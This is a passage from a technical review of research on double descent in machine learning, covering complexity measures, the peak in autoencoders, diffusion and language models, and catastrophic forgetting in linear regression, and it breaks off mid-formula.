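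The two-axis description is less convincing here than for trees, because someone who adds features and runs gradient descent from zero follows the same procedure on both sides of the threshold. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, proves that a double-descent curve occurs for a fixed prediction problem when only the number of random combinations of the original features changes. Varying one quantity can therefore produce the curve, although the effects of varying it differ before and after the threshold.

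### The effective number of parameters

Curth and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity that would not require finding the hidden axes case by case. All the methods they studied predict by weighting the training labels. At an input $x$, the prediction is the sum of the $n$ labels multiplied by the entries of a weight vector $s(x)$. A nearest-neighbour method that averages $k$ neighbours, for example, gives each of them a weight of $1/k$ and everything else zero. For a set of $m$ inputs, the effective number of parameters is

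$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|s(x_j)\|^2,$$

which is $n$ times the average squared length of the weight vector. For $k$ nearest neighbours it equals $n/k$. For least squares with $p<n$ parameters, measured at the training inputs, it equals $p$.

Classical statistics measured the effective number of parameters, $p_{\text{eff}}$, at the training inputs, where it is the same for every interpolating model. Each training input gets its own label back, so the weight vector has a single 1 and $p_{\text{eff}}=n$. At test inputs, the weights can differ between models. If every leaf holds one training example, a single tree copies one label and has $p_{\text{eff}}=n$. If 20 such trees each copy a different label, each of those labels has weight 1/20 and $p_{\text{eff}}$ drops to $n/20$, even though the forest has 20 times as many leaves.

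The weak-features model of Belkin, Hsu and Xu shows what this does to a double-descent curve. With 100 examples and 1,000 equally important features, $p_{\text{eff}}$ at test inputs is $100\,p/(99-p)$ below the threshold and $10{,}000/(p-101)$ above it:

| Features seen, $p$ | $p_{\text{eff}}$ at test inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 102 | 1.94 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 10.9 |
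| 200 | 101 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.91 |

In order of increasing $p_{\text{eff}}$, the errors are 1.01, 0.91, 1.73, 1.94, 10.1 and 10.9, a shallow dip followed by a long rise. The second descent disappears because $p_{\text{eff}}$ peaks at the threshold, and adding features beyond that point lowers it. Curth and colleagues found the same pattern for trees, boosting and random features on the digit data.

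The measure needs test inputs but not their labels, so it can help choose between models that all have zero training error. Curth and colleagues illustrate this with a small boosting example, which they call anecdotal. They deliberately left deep networks out.

### Is the folding built in?

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that $p_{\text{eff}}$ is close to being test error under another name. They prove that if the training and test labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights do not depend on the labels, the expected test error is exactly

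$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p_{\text{eff}}}{n}\Big).$$

Plotting error against $p_{\text{eff}}$ therefore means plotting it against the model's error on noise. Where amplified noise causes the peak, the models with the highest error must be at the far right of the plot, so the plot cannot show a second descent.

The objection is serious, but Allerbo and Schön slightly overstate it when they say that double descent can never occur "by construction". The measure leaves out bias, so it does not determine the test error. In the table, the models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same $p_{\text{eff}}$ but errors of 1.94 and 1.73. The objection does establish that the folded plot is weak evidence. The plot shows that the peak comes from noise, which the exact solution had already shown, and it would have looked much the same whichever side was right about the axes.

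The claim about hidden axes is easier to test, because double descent from varying a single setting, with one training procedure, would count against it. Allerbo and Schön report such a case in gradient boosting on photographs of cats and dogs, where they varied only the maximum depth of the trees. Their result suggests that boosting can produce double descent without a switch to averaging, though it does not invalidate Curth and colleagues' analysis of Belkin's boosting experiment.

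Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, offer a version that works for any predictor, including ones that do not weight labels. They take the gap between a model's test and training error and ask how many parameters an ordinary least-squares fit to normal features would need to have the same gap. That number, $d$, solves

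$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\sigma^2}=\frac dn+\frac{d}{n-d-1},$$

and always lies between 0 and $n-1$. One variant uses the real labels, so bias counts towards complexity. Another, the intrinsic version, trains and tests the model on pure noise.

For minimum-norm regression, Patil and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $n$ and $p$, the intrinsic number rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it. In the weak-features example, it equals the number of features for the models with 50 and 90 features, and is 91, 58 and 41 for those with 110, 200 and 1,000. It cannot fall below about 38, however many features are added, because an exact fit to noise always leaves a gap of more than $\sigma^2$. When error is plotted against the intrinsic number, the two sides of the curve are clearly separate. An ordinary fit with 58 features has an error of 2.30, while the 200-feature model, whose intrinsic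 number is also 58, has an error of 1.73.

The same separation appears when error is plotted against the norm of the coefficients. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (later retitled *The φ Curve*), find a U-shaped branch for underparameterised models and a second branch on which error rises almost linearly with the norm. They do not claim that the norm is the best measure of complexity. Still, if an overparameterised model has lower error than a smaller one of equal measured complexity, recounting the parameters does not fully explain the effect of the extra features.

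Estimating Patil and colleagues' number takes an estimate of the noise level and cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, but it doesn't require the final test set. Because the number comes from an estimate of test error, it is more a description of how well a model generalises than a prediction of it.

### A measure that ignores the labels

Allerbo and Schön's own measure depends on the features $\varphi(x)$ that a model computes from its inputs:

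$$\mathrm{FC}=1-\mathbb E_{x,x'}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')}{\|\varphi(x)\|\,\|\varphi(x')\|}\right)^2\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the features of two random inputs. If all inputs have the same features, the model can only output a constant, and FC is 0. If the features of different inputs are perpendicular, the prediction at one input does not restrict the prediction at another, and FC is close to 1. For models with fixed features, FC can be estimated from the training inputs alone.

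Double descent survives a change of axis if and only if the new measure keeps rising past the interpolation threshold. Stretching or squeezing the axis cannot remove a peak, but reversing its direction can. With $p$ isotropic normal features, the average squared cosine is $1/p$, so FC is $1-1/p$. This rises with every added feature, so double descent must survive in that model.

In their experiments it also survived for random Fourier features and forests. The forest result directly contradicts Curth and colleagues' measure, and a small example shows why. Suppose two inputs share a leaf in one tree but not in another. Their squared similarity is 1 in the first tree and 0 in the second, an average of ½. In the forest made of both trees, their similarity is ½, so its square is ¼. Averaging trees thus lowers the squared similarity and raises FC, but it also shortens the weight vectors and lowers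 $p_{\text{eff}}$. Both measures are accurate, but they measure different kinds of complexity. A forest has a higher FC because it can represent more functions than a tree, and a lower $p_{\text{eff}}$ because it is less sensitive to noise in the labels.

However, FC can rank the models in the second descent but is a poor measure of how far apart they are. For Fourier features made of cosine and sine pairs, its average is at most $1/(2N)$ below the infinite-width value, where $N$ is the number of waves. In Belkin's digit experiment, the entire second descent would fall within the last 0.00005 of a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

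Because networks change their features as they train, Allerbo and Schön compute FC repeatedly during training and average the values, giving more weight to steps that lowered the training loss more. As features, they use the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. On MNIST they copied the 2019 procedure, including its switch from reused to random starting weights at the threshold. The second descent began exactly at that switch. By their measure, the large, randomly initialised networks were less complex than the small ones, and plotting error against FC removed the double descent.

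Allerbo and Schön conclude that the MNIST curve "may well be an artifact" of the change in initialisation. That is plausible for much of the peak's height, but they did not run the MNIST networks with random weights at every size. Belkin's group had done so and still found a visible peak. Allerbo and Schön's second network experiment is also evidence against the explanation. With the same random initialisation throughout, networks trained on the cat and dog photographs still had a double descent in the number of hidden units. It disappeared only when they replaced that number with FC.

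The network results come from networks with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 small images, with FC computed from 20 of those images at a time. They also depend on how the training steps are weighted, and a different weighting might make the measure rise where it now falls. FC doesn't predict test error, so no test result could refute it as a definition. But repeating the calculation on the deep networks of Nakkiran and colleagues could refute the finding that large networks end up less complex.

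### Larger models as more compressible models

Wilson accepts the second descent as real and attributes it to the inductive biases of larger models. His general idea is a soft inductive bias, which keeps the model flexible but ranks the solutions that fit the data equally well. One example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power of $x$, so that it uses high powers only when the data require them. In his simulations, it matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size.

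Wilson proposes that enlarging a network strengthens such a bias even without an added penalty. Beyond the threshold, flat solutions, whose weights can move a little without raising the loss, take up a growing share of the space of exact fits, so training is more likely to find one. Flat solutions need less precise weights and therefore compress better. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low enough, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. If these results hold, gradient descent cannot be the only source of the bias.

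He measures flatness by effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the training loss and $\alpha$ is a constant. It roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves sharply. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) introduced this explanation and reported that, among models with almost no training error, $N_{\text{eff}}$ accounts for nearly all the variation in test error. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, Wilson shows it rising up to the interpolation regime and falling as the network widens further. It requires only the training set, a real advantage over $p_{\text{eff}}$.

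Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression $N_{\text{eff}}$ does not fall once there are more parameters than examples. The isotropic case supports this: with 100 examples and $\alpha=10$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 73 at 100 features, 92 at 200 and 99 at 1,000. Extra features strengthen the weakest directions, which lowers the noise but also makes each of those directions count for more in $N_{\text{eff}}$. Wilson does show a linear model in which $N_{\text{eff}}$ follows the second descent, where each feature consists of the label plus noise. But since $N_{\text{eff}}$ rises in the isotropic case, it cannot be a general explanation even within linear models.

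Compressed file size is a better test of Wilson's idea. His bound on the error for new data adds the training error to a term that grows with the length of the model's description, and one can calculate it by compressing the trained network. For a network with millions of parameters, this kind of bound has guaranteed an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 with 95% confidence. Wilson also claims that larger models take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, and experiments could easily contradict this. If the test error of a series of networks fell as they grew past the threshold, but their compressed size rose, his explanation would be wrong for that series.

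The guarantee is loose when labels are noisy. If 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong at random, a network that fits them all has to encode which ones are wrong and what each was changed to. This takes at least about 0.94 nats per example (a nat is about 1.44 bits), whatever the network's size. The guarantee for such a network therefore cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.94/2}$, or 69%, although the best possible error on equally noisy test labels is 20%. The peak is also clearest when labels are noisy. Compression may still determine which of two interpolating networks does better in that case, but the bound is too loose to show it.

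### The universal-compression bound

Cheng and Spiegel also start from compression, but they compare ways of predicting instead of ways of measuring size. A predictor that gives probability $q$ to the correct label needs $-\log q$ nats to encode it, so test loss is a code length. They prove that the loss of a single best fit, beyond the unavoidable part, is at most the sum of four terms:

- the change in that loss when the true source of the data gives way to the closest source the model can represent
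- the lowest worst-case cost that any predictor must pay for not knowing the right parameters
- the extra cost of the particular prior, the weighting of parameter settings chosen before seeing the data
- the worst-case gap between the single best fit and a Bayesian average over all settings.

When a larger model includes everything in a smaller one, the error from not knowing the parameters can only grow, so it cannot produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the second descent comes from the gap between the single fit and the average.

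They calculated the terms exactly for a toy model that sorts 64 inputs into bins and estimates a class probability in each. As the number of bins grew, the loss from not knowing the parameters rose steadily, while the gap rose to a peak and then fell. An empty bin defaults to a probability of one half, so the gap probably fell because a growing share of new inputs landed in empty bins and got this cautious prediction.

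For networks, the main evidence is the experiment with completely random labels, where single fits had a peak in test loss and the approximate Bayesian average did not. A network whose last layer is all zeros represents random labels perfectly, so the first term is zero. The difference of 6.36 nats at width 14 is therefore a lower bound on the gap, if the method samples correctly from the plausible weight settings. Similarly, forests trained on MNIST had a sharp peak in loss, while a Bayesian ensemble of regression trees had a much lower loss near the threshold.

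This account predicts that the peak occurs only in single fits and should disappear under exact Bayesian averaging with a suitable prior. A peak that persisted would refute the account, but exact averaging is infeasible for networks of this size. No one can yet use the bound to forecast a curve, either. Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate its last three terms for their networks or show that it is close to the actual loss. The gap in the bound is also a worst case over every source the network could represent, so it may not fall when the loss on one dataset does. The experiments are stronger evidence for their account of the peak than the inequality is, but they do not explain why a single fit improves again in larger networks.

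## Which models and data show the peak, 2020–2026

Most of the evidence for double descent comes from regression and image classification. Since 2020, researchers have looked for the peak in other models and data and found curves with one peak, several peaks or none.

### Curves with several peaks

Test error peaks in linear regression when the number of training examples $n$ equals the number of inputs $d$, but in a neural network when $n$ is close to the number of parameters $p$. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) showed that these are two different peaks and that a single model can have both as $n$ increases.

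They analysed random-feature regression on a linear true function with noisy labels. When $d$ is large, each feature behaves like a linear function of the inputs plus an independent random term. If $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function that produces the features and $z$ is a standard normal variable, the linear part's share of a feature's strength is

$$r=\frac{\big(\mathbb E[\varphi'(z)]\big)^2}{\mathbb E[\varphi(z)^2]}.$$

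The share is 1 for a linear function, about 0.93 for the S-shaped function tanh, 0.5 for ReLU and 0 for the absolute value.

The linear parts of the features vary in only $d$ directions, however many features there are. At $n=d$, fitting those directions amplifies label noise, as in linear regression. The random terms act like a ridge penalty, as in Mei and Montanari's model, and keep this linear peak finite. At $n=p$, the whole feature matrix becomes nearly singular, which causes the nonlinear peak, and nothing in the features limits that peak. With tanh features, only the nonlinear peak appeared when the noise was half as strong as the signal, but both peaks appeared when it was five times as strong. Three-layer networks with 196 inputs behaved the same way.

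The linear peak comes only from label noise and forms early in training. Adding a penalty or averaging several models hardly changes it, because the random terms already regularise it. The nonlinear peak also comes from the random choice of features, so it appears even without label noise. Either method suppresses this peak. "Triple descent" is a slightly imprecise name, since test error usually does not fall before the first peak.

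Correlated inputs can produce more peaks. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) derives curves with any number of descents when the inputs fall into groups of very different strength, and also finds several peaks within one training run. Its examples use almost no regularisation, with a penalty of $10^{-7}$ for three groups and $10^{-13}$ for four.

Chen, Min, Belkin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Multiple Descent* that the shape of the test-error curve can be controlled by choosing the features. They add features one at a time to a linear regression with a fixed number of examples, $n$. From $n+8$ features onwards, any sequence of rises and falls is possible. Adding a normally distributed feature with a suitable variance lowers the expected test error. Adding one whose values cluster around $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$ can raise it by any amount. Below the interpolation threshold,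 a new feature can never lower the error in their model, because there is no bias left to remove.

The very large rises occur only when every training value of the new feature falls in the middle cluster, so that a test value in an outer cluster is far larger than any value in the training set. With ten examples, this happens in one in 59,049 training sets. Chen and colleagues remark that complicated curves rarely appear in practice unless they are deliberately constructed. Their theorem shows that linear regression need not follow double descent, but it gives no reason to expect many peaks on ordinary data.

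### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer, the bottleneck. The input is also the target, so noise in the input acts as label noise.

Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on partly noisy data and tested them on clean data. On artificial data with 50 dimensions, they added noise with about 32 times the power of the signal to 90% of the training examples. Test error peaked both as the hidden layers widened and as the bottleneck widened. It did not peak when at most 20% of the examples were noisy, or when 80% were noisy but the noise was only as strong as the signal. On measurements of gene activity in single cells, with noise about 50 times as strong as the signal, test error peaked twice.

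Linear autoencoders had no peak. Rahimi and colleagues prove that their test error can only fall as the bottleneck widens, and that the width of the other layers makes no difference. The proof assumes enough training examples to span every input dimension. In that case, a linear autoencoder with a bottleneck narrower than its input cannot reproduce all its noisy training examples, so it never reaches an interpolation threshold, and the theorem does not establish what would happen if it did.

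The second descent had limited practical value in one of their tests, which used autoencoders to detect anomalies. With many anomalies in the training data, accuracy dropped near the peak and recovered in larger models, but only to the level of the small ones.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and have a network predict that noise. Large diffusion models often memorise their training images, even though this training is a regression problem, where one might expect a second descent. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second descent and memorisation can both occur.

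Let $n$ be the number of training images and $m$ the number of noisy copies made from each. If $x_i$ is an image, $\xi_{ij}$ is the noise in its $j$th copy and $t$ sets the noise level, the network $\hat\xi$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\|\hat\xi(y_{ij})-\xi_{ij}\big\|^2,\qquad y_{ij}=e^{-t}x_i+\sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;\xi_{ij}.$$

The network sees $nm$ pairs of inputs and targets, but they form only $n$ clusters, one around each image.

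Urfin and colleagues solved this problem for random features. With $p$ features and $d$ pixels, the model has $pd$ parameters, and an exact fit to $m$ copies of each of $n$ images has to satisfy $nmd$ equations. The interpolation threshold, where test loss peaks, is therefore at $p=nm$. But test loss starts to rise at about $p=n$, whatever $m$ is. With 1,000 images and ten copies of each, it starts to rise at about 1,000 features and peaks at 10,000.

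For $m=1$, test loss beyond the peak falls below its first minimum, as in many regression problems. Overfitting starts to do lasting harm as early as $m=2$. For larger $m$, the loss still falls after the peak but levels off above its first minimum, and the plateau is higher when the noise level $t$ is small. As $m$ goes to infinity, the peak disappears, leaving only the first minimum and the rise after it.

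They then trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks commonly used in diffusion models, on 32 × 32 greyscale photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset. Training sets ranged from 512 to 8,192 images, and networks from about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. Each network trained for two million steps. Test loss again fell, rose to a peak and fell to a high plateau. More images and more copies moved the peak towards larger networks. The peak lay roughly where the number of parameters equalled $nmd$, which is about 17 million for 2,048 images and eight copies.

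To explain the plateau, Urfin and colleagues compare two test losses, one on new images with new noise and the other on the training images with new noise. Beyond the threshold, the second loss becomes very small. The network has learned to remove new noise, but only by moving each noisy image back towards a training image.

They call this malign overfitting. Training still favours a smooth fit, which averages out the randomness in the particular noise copies. But the fit approaches the best denoiser for a distribution containing only the $n$ training images. Bias and variance in the random-feature model are consistent with this account. Variance peaks at the threshold and then falls, while bias starts to rise before the peak and stays high. Small models are biased because they cannot represent the right function, but the bias in large models comes from the training objective, so adding parameters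 does not remove it.

In ordinary training, each pass through the data draws new noise, so $m$ is roughly the number of passes. Urfin and colleagues estimate that it is about 2,000 for two well-known image models. If the $nmd$ rule held for CIFAR-10's colour images, the peak would come at about 300 billion parameters. They do not expect the rule to hold in general, but a peak near that size would explain why practitioners see test loss rise with model size and never see it fall again.

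Early stopping removed the peak in the U-Nets' test loss, and the largest early-stopped networks had the lowest loss. However, the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, still showed double descent, worsening and then improving as the early-stopped networks grew. Urfin and colleagues suspect that stopping at the lowest distance instead of the lowest loss would remove this peak too. The network results come from a single dataset and models much smaller than the best current ones, and the noise copies stayed fixed throughout training.

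### Two cases without a peak

An echo state network is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights. In *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) found no peak when the network is linear, but random projections of the same data had a clear peak where the number of features equalled the number of examples.

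Their formula for the test error contains the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, $\alpha$ tends to the number of independent directions in the features divided by the number of examples, so the error peaks only if that ratio reaches 1. In a linear echo state network, the weight of an input shrinks exponentially with its age. If it halves at every step, an input from 50 steps ago has a weight of about $10^{-15}$, which is close to the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. Adding neurons then adds almost no new directions, and the ratio stays below 1 if there are many more examples than remembered steps. The features have low rank only in practice, so the absence of a peak depends on finite precision or a small penalty.

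The second case is image classification with clean labels. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, Gu (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits, as many as Belkin and colleagues had used. With unaltered labels, test error fell steadily as the network widened, even past the interpolation threshold at about 15 hidden units. A peak appeared when 10% or 20% of the images received random labels. Belkin's group had found a peak without adding noise, but they used squared error and reused weights.

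Gu found a peak on CIFAR-10 without added noise, in five-layer convolutional networks and in ResNet18s. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen only a plateau for ResNet18, so the result on CIFAR-10 seems to depend on details of training. Gu suggests that CIFAR-10 has more labelling mistakes than the digits or is a harder task. The two datasets differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

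### Sufficient conditions from sparse sensing

*Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) shows when a peak occurs in a common engineering problem, reconstructing a whole system from a few measurements, such as the temperature of all the oceans from 100 sensors. Engineers first use past data to find a small number of typical patterns, or modes, then choose the combination of modes that best matches the sensor readings. The number of modes $r$ corresponds to the number of parameters, and the number of sensors corresponds to the number of examples.

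They took 1,727 weekly maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 44,219 points, and used 100 modes and up to 200 sensors. They varied four yes-or-no choices, which gave 16 combinations:

- whether an algorithm or chance placed the sensors
- whether the temperatures contained anything beyond the 100 modes
- whether the readings were noisy
- whether the reconstruction used plain least squares or a form of ridge regression.

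Ridge regression removed the peak in every combination. With least squares, a peak needed both what Klishin and colleagues call a pathological signal and what they call an amplifier. The pathological signal is anything in the readings that the modes cannot represent, either measurement noise or leftover temperature patterns. The amplifier is a set of sensors that barely distinguishes some combinations of modes, so the fit divides by a very small number. Without a pathological signal, 100 sensors reconstructed the temperatures perfectly.

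Error amplification can begin before the interpolation threshold. With well-placed sensors, the error jumped to about ten times the natural variation of the data near 100 sensors. With randomly placed sensors, it reached that level at the 24th sensor, which happened to be where the modelled temperature hardly varies, and it exceeded 100 times the natural variation at 100 sensors. A formula with no adjustable constants reproduced all 16 curves, so the explanation is well supported for this problem.

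These conditions also fit McKelvey's perpendicular waves, which had noise but no amplifier at the threshold. The conditions are only an analogy for deep networks, because the features change during training.

### Language models and how often they see a text

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent matters little in practice. They point out that the peak generally does not appear in the large studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They attribute its absence to regularisation and to parameter count being a poor measure of complexity. They see little value in explaining double descent for its own sake, since practitioners do not face it, but they think it can still help to test broader theories of deep learning.

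The absence of a peak in scaling studies of language models is weak evidence about overparameterised models, because such studies mostly train on fresh text. If a model trains on each passage only once, its loss on the next passage is already a test loss, and it has little chance to memorise anything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that they could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to fit its training text exactly.

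Results differ when a model trains many times on a fixed text. Morris and colleagues trained models on subsets of a web-text collection and found that test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. They found the same pattern with random strings. A model with 6.9 million parameters can hold about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 of their random sequences. The best possible prediction for random strings gives every token the same probability, so the later fall in loss only means that the model has stopped making confident but wrong predictions.

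*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports a peak in test loss during training. When 90% of the training data was text repeated between 100 and 10,000 times, test loss fell, rose and fell again. With 50% repeated data, the peak became a long plateau. Both the peak and the plateau occurred as the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. The remaining data, which were not repeated, may have contributed to the second descent.

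Experiments that repeat all the training text have found the rise in test loss more readily than the second descent. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency in Autoregressive vs. Discrete*, trained 12-layer transformers of many widths on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare for up to 50 epochs. In models that predict the next token, test loss began to rise with width after 21 epochs and peaked at a width of about 400. It stayed high at larger widths, with no pronounced second descent. Early stopping eliminated the rise.

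Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the strong second descent seen in image classification may not apply to language models that generate text. Their experiment is too small to settle this, and it probably did not cross the threshold at which a model can store its whole training text. By Morris's estimate, that takes 1.3 million parameters, and the token embedding table alone has 20 million at width 400. The number of epochs more likely limited how well the models fit the text.

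In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. Training a model with 300 million parameters for too many epochs raised its test loss. Even with the best number of epochs and learning rate for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They note that a well-known scaling study from 2020 also contains a case where larger models do worse on a fixed amount of data.

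Stronger weight decay removed the rise. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, compared with the usual 0.1, and test loss then fell steadily across all four sizes tested. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{loss}=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. They infer that no single model trained this way would get below 3.43, although a curve with three constants fitted to four points is a fragile basis for that limit. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each already gave a loss below 3.43. For large groups, the best individual members trained longer and with less weight decay than the best single model.

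These experiments do not test whether a second descent exists in very large language models, because choosing the best number of epochs stops training before the model fits its data exactly. They do show that overfitting that worsens with model size is a practical problem when text is scarce. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining quadruples, which makes repeating text more attractive. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies how to train on repeated text and finds that smaller batches can reach a lower test loss even under a fixed deadline.

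Jeffares and van der Schaar are right that developers who train on fresh text need not worry about the peak. Their argument is weaker for repeated text and diffusion models, where developers can see test error rise and have to regularise against it. Even in these cases, training in practice seldom reaches the second descent.

### Conditions that recur

A clear peak appears only when the model cannot predict some part of the training targets from a general rule. That part can come from label noise, input noise, a pattern the model cannot capture, or the random noise in a diffusion model's targets. A small unpredictable part may not be enough to produce a clear peak, as with the autoencoders and the clean digits.

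The model must also fit that part almost exactly, using directions that the training data barely constrain. Linear autoencoders with a narrow bottleneck cannot fit it that closely, and extra neurons in a linear echo state network add almost no new directions. Training must last long enough to fit these weakly constrained directions, and regularisation must be too weak to suppress them. A language model trained on its text only once does not train long enough to fit them.

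For a second descent to reach a lower error, the smooth function that fits all the training targets must also be close to the function the user wants. This is often true in regression with one target per example, but in a diffusion model with many noisy copies of each image, the function that fits all the targets reproduces the training set.

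## Catastrophic forgetting in overparameterised linear models, from 2022

An overparameterised model that has fitted one dataset exactly still has the capacity to fit others, but it may lose the earlier fits if it trains on several datasets in turn. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out how severe this loss can be for linear models. Their motivating example is a pedestrian detector for cars that has to learn in several countries, one at a time, and may return to some of them later. The task stays the same, but the landscape can change from city to forest to desert.

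Evron and colleagues train a linear model on $T$ tasks in sequence. Task $m$ consists of inputs $X_m$ and labels $y_m$, and the model has $d$ parameters $w$, which start at zero. Gradient descent trains the model on each task until it fits exactly, without access to any other task's data. Each task has infinitely many exact fits. Evron and colleagues assume that at least one parameter vector with norm at most 1 fits every task exactly, and $w^*$ denotes the minimum-norm vector that does so. They scale the inputs so that no $X_m$ has a singular value above 1.

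### Training as a sequence of projections

Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution, and from any other start it reaches the exact fit nearest that start. If the learner trains on task $\tau(t)$ at step $t$, then

$$w_t-w^*=\Pi_{\tau(t)}\,(w_{t-1}-w^*),$$

where $\Pi_m$ removes from a vector the part that is a weighted sum of task $m$'s inputs. Training on a task is therefore a projection onto the set of its exact fits.

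Repeating the tasks can undo the forgetting. In the earlier two-parameter example, with the tasks $x_1+x_2=2$ and $x_1=0$, one round of training ended at (0, 1). A second round moves the parameters to (0.5, 1.5) and then to (0, 1.5), and a third ends at (0, 1.75). The output on the first task rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches the target of 2, although each step trains on only one task.

Each projection forms a right-angled triangle with $w^*$, so by Pythagoras's theorem

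$$\|w_{t-1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2+\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|^2.$$

Each move reduces the parameters' squared distance from $w^*$ by exactly the squared length of the move, so they never get further from $w^*$. Most of the later proofs use this identity.

When every task has a single example, the procedure is the Kaczmarz method, which Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. Mathematicians had studied it and similar projection methods for decades, but mainly to find how fast the parameters approach a joint solution. Evron and colleagues studied the size of the errors on earlier tasks, for which the results are more favourable.

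### When an order of tasks is catastrophic

Evron and colleagues define forgetting after $k$ steps as the average squared error on the tasks trained so far:

$$F(k)=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big\|X_{\tau(t)}w_k-y_{\tau(t)}\big\|^2.$$

With their scaling, $F(k)$ lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case forgetting of a task order is the largest $F(k)$ that any jointly solvable collection of tasks can produce. They call the order catastrophic if this worst case does not tend to zero as $k$ grows. This is stricter than the usual meaning of catastrophic forgetting, because a model may forget a lot after one pass and still recover when the tasks repeat.

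If the learner sees each task only once, forgetting can be almost total. Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting over $k$ tasks is within a constant times $1/\sqrt k$ of 1. In their construction, consecutive tasks are similar, so each projection barely reduces the distance to $w^*$, and most of the tasks are close to the first one.

In a small version with two parameters and $w^*=(1,0)$, the first 950 tasks are nearly identical. Each has an input close to (0, 1) and a label close to 0, so the untrained model already fits them almost perfectly. The inputs of the next 50 tasks turn in steps of 1.8° until they reach (1, 0), whose label is 1. Each step multiplies the parameters' distance to $w^*$ by $\cos 1.8°$, or 0.9995, so after 50 steps the distance is still 0.976. The parameters end near (1, 0.976), and the model outputs about 0.976 on the first 950 tasks, where the right answer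 is about 0. Forgetting is about 0.93 over all 1,000 tasks, while the untrained model's average error on them is about 0.025.

The model's performance on each new task would not reveal the forgetting. Online learning measures this performance by regret, which here is the average error on each task just before training on it. In the example, regret is about 0.00005. By the identity above, these errors add up to at most 1, so the average regret is at most $1/k$ in any order, while forgetting has no such limit. Regret can also exceed forgetting. With two perpendicular tasks, forgetting is zero but regret can be as high as ½.

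### Two tasks and the angle between them

For two tasks, forgetting depends on the principal angles between them. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any weighted sum of the first task's inputs and any weighted sum of the second's. Each further angle is found the same way, using only weighted sums at right angles to those already chosen.

Evron and colleagues prove that, whatever the labels, training on the second task causes no forgetting of the first if and only if every principal angle is 0° or 90°. If a direction in one task is perpendicular to the other task's inputs, training along it does not change the predictions on the other task. Because a joint solution exists, the two tasks' labels must agree along any direction they share, so the model has already learned from the first task what the second requires along that direction.

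Now let the two tasks alternate for $k$ steps, with $k$ even. Forgetting is at most

$$\frac12\,\max_i\;(\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}\,(1-\cos^2\theta_i),$$

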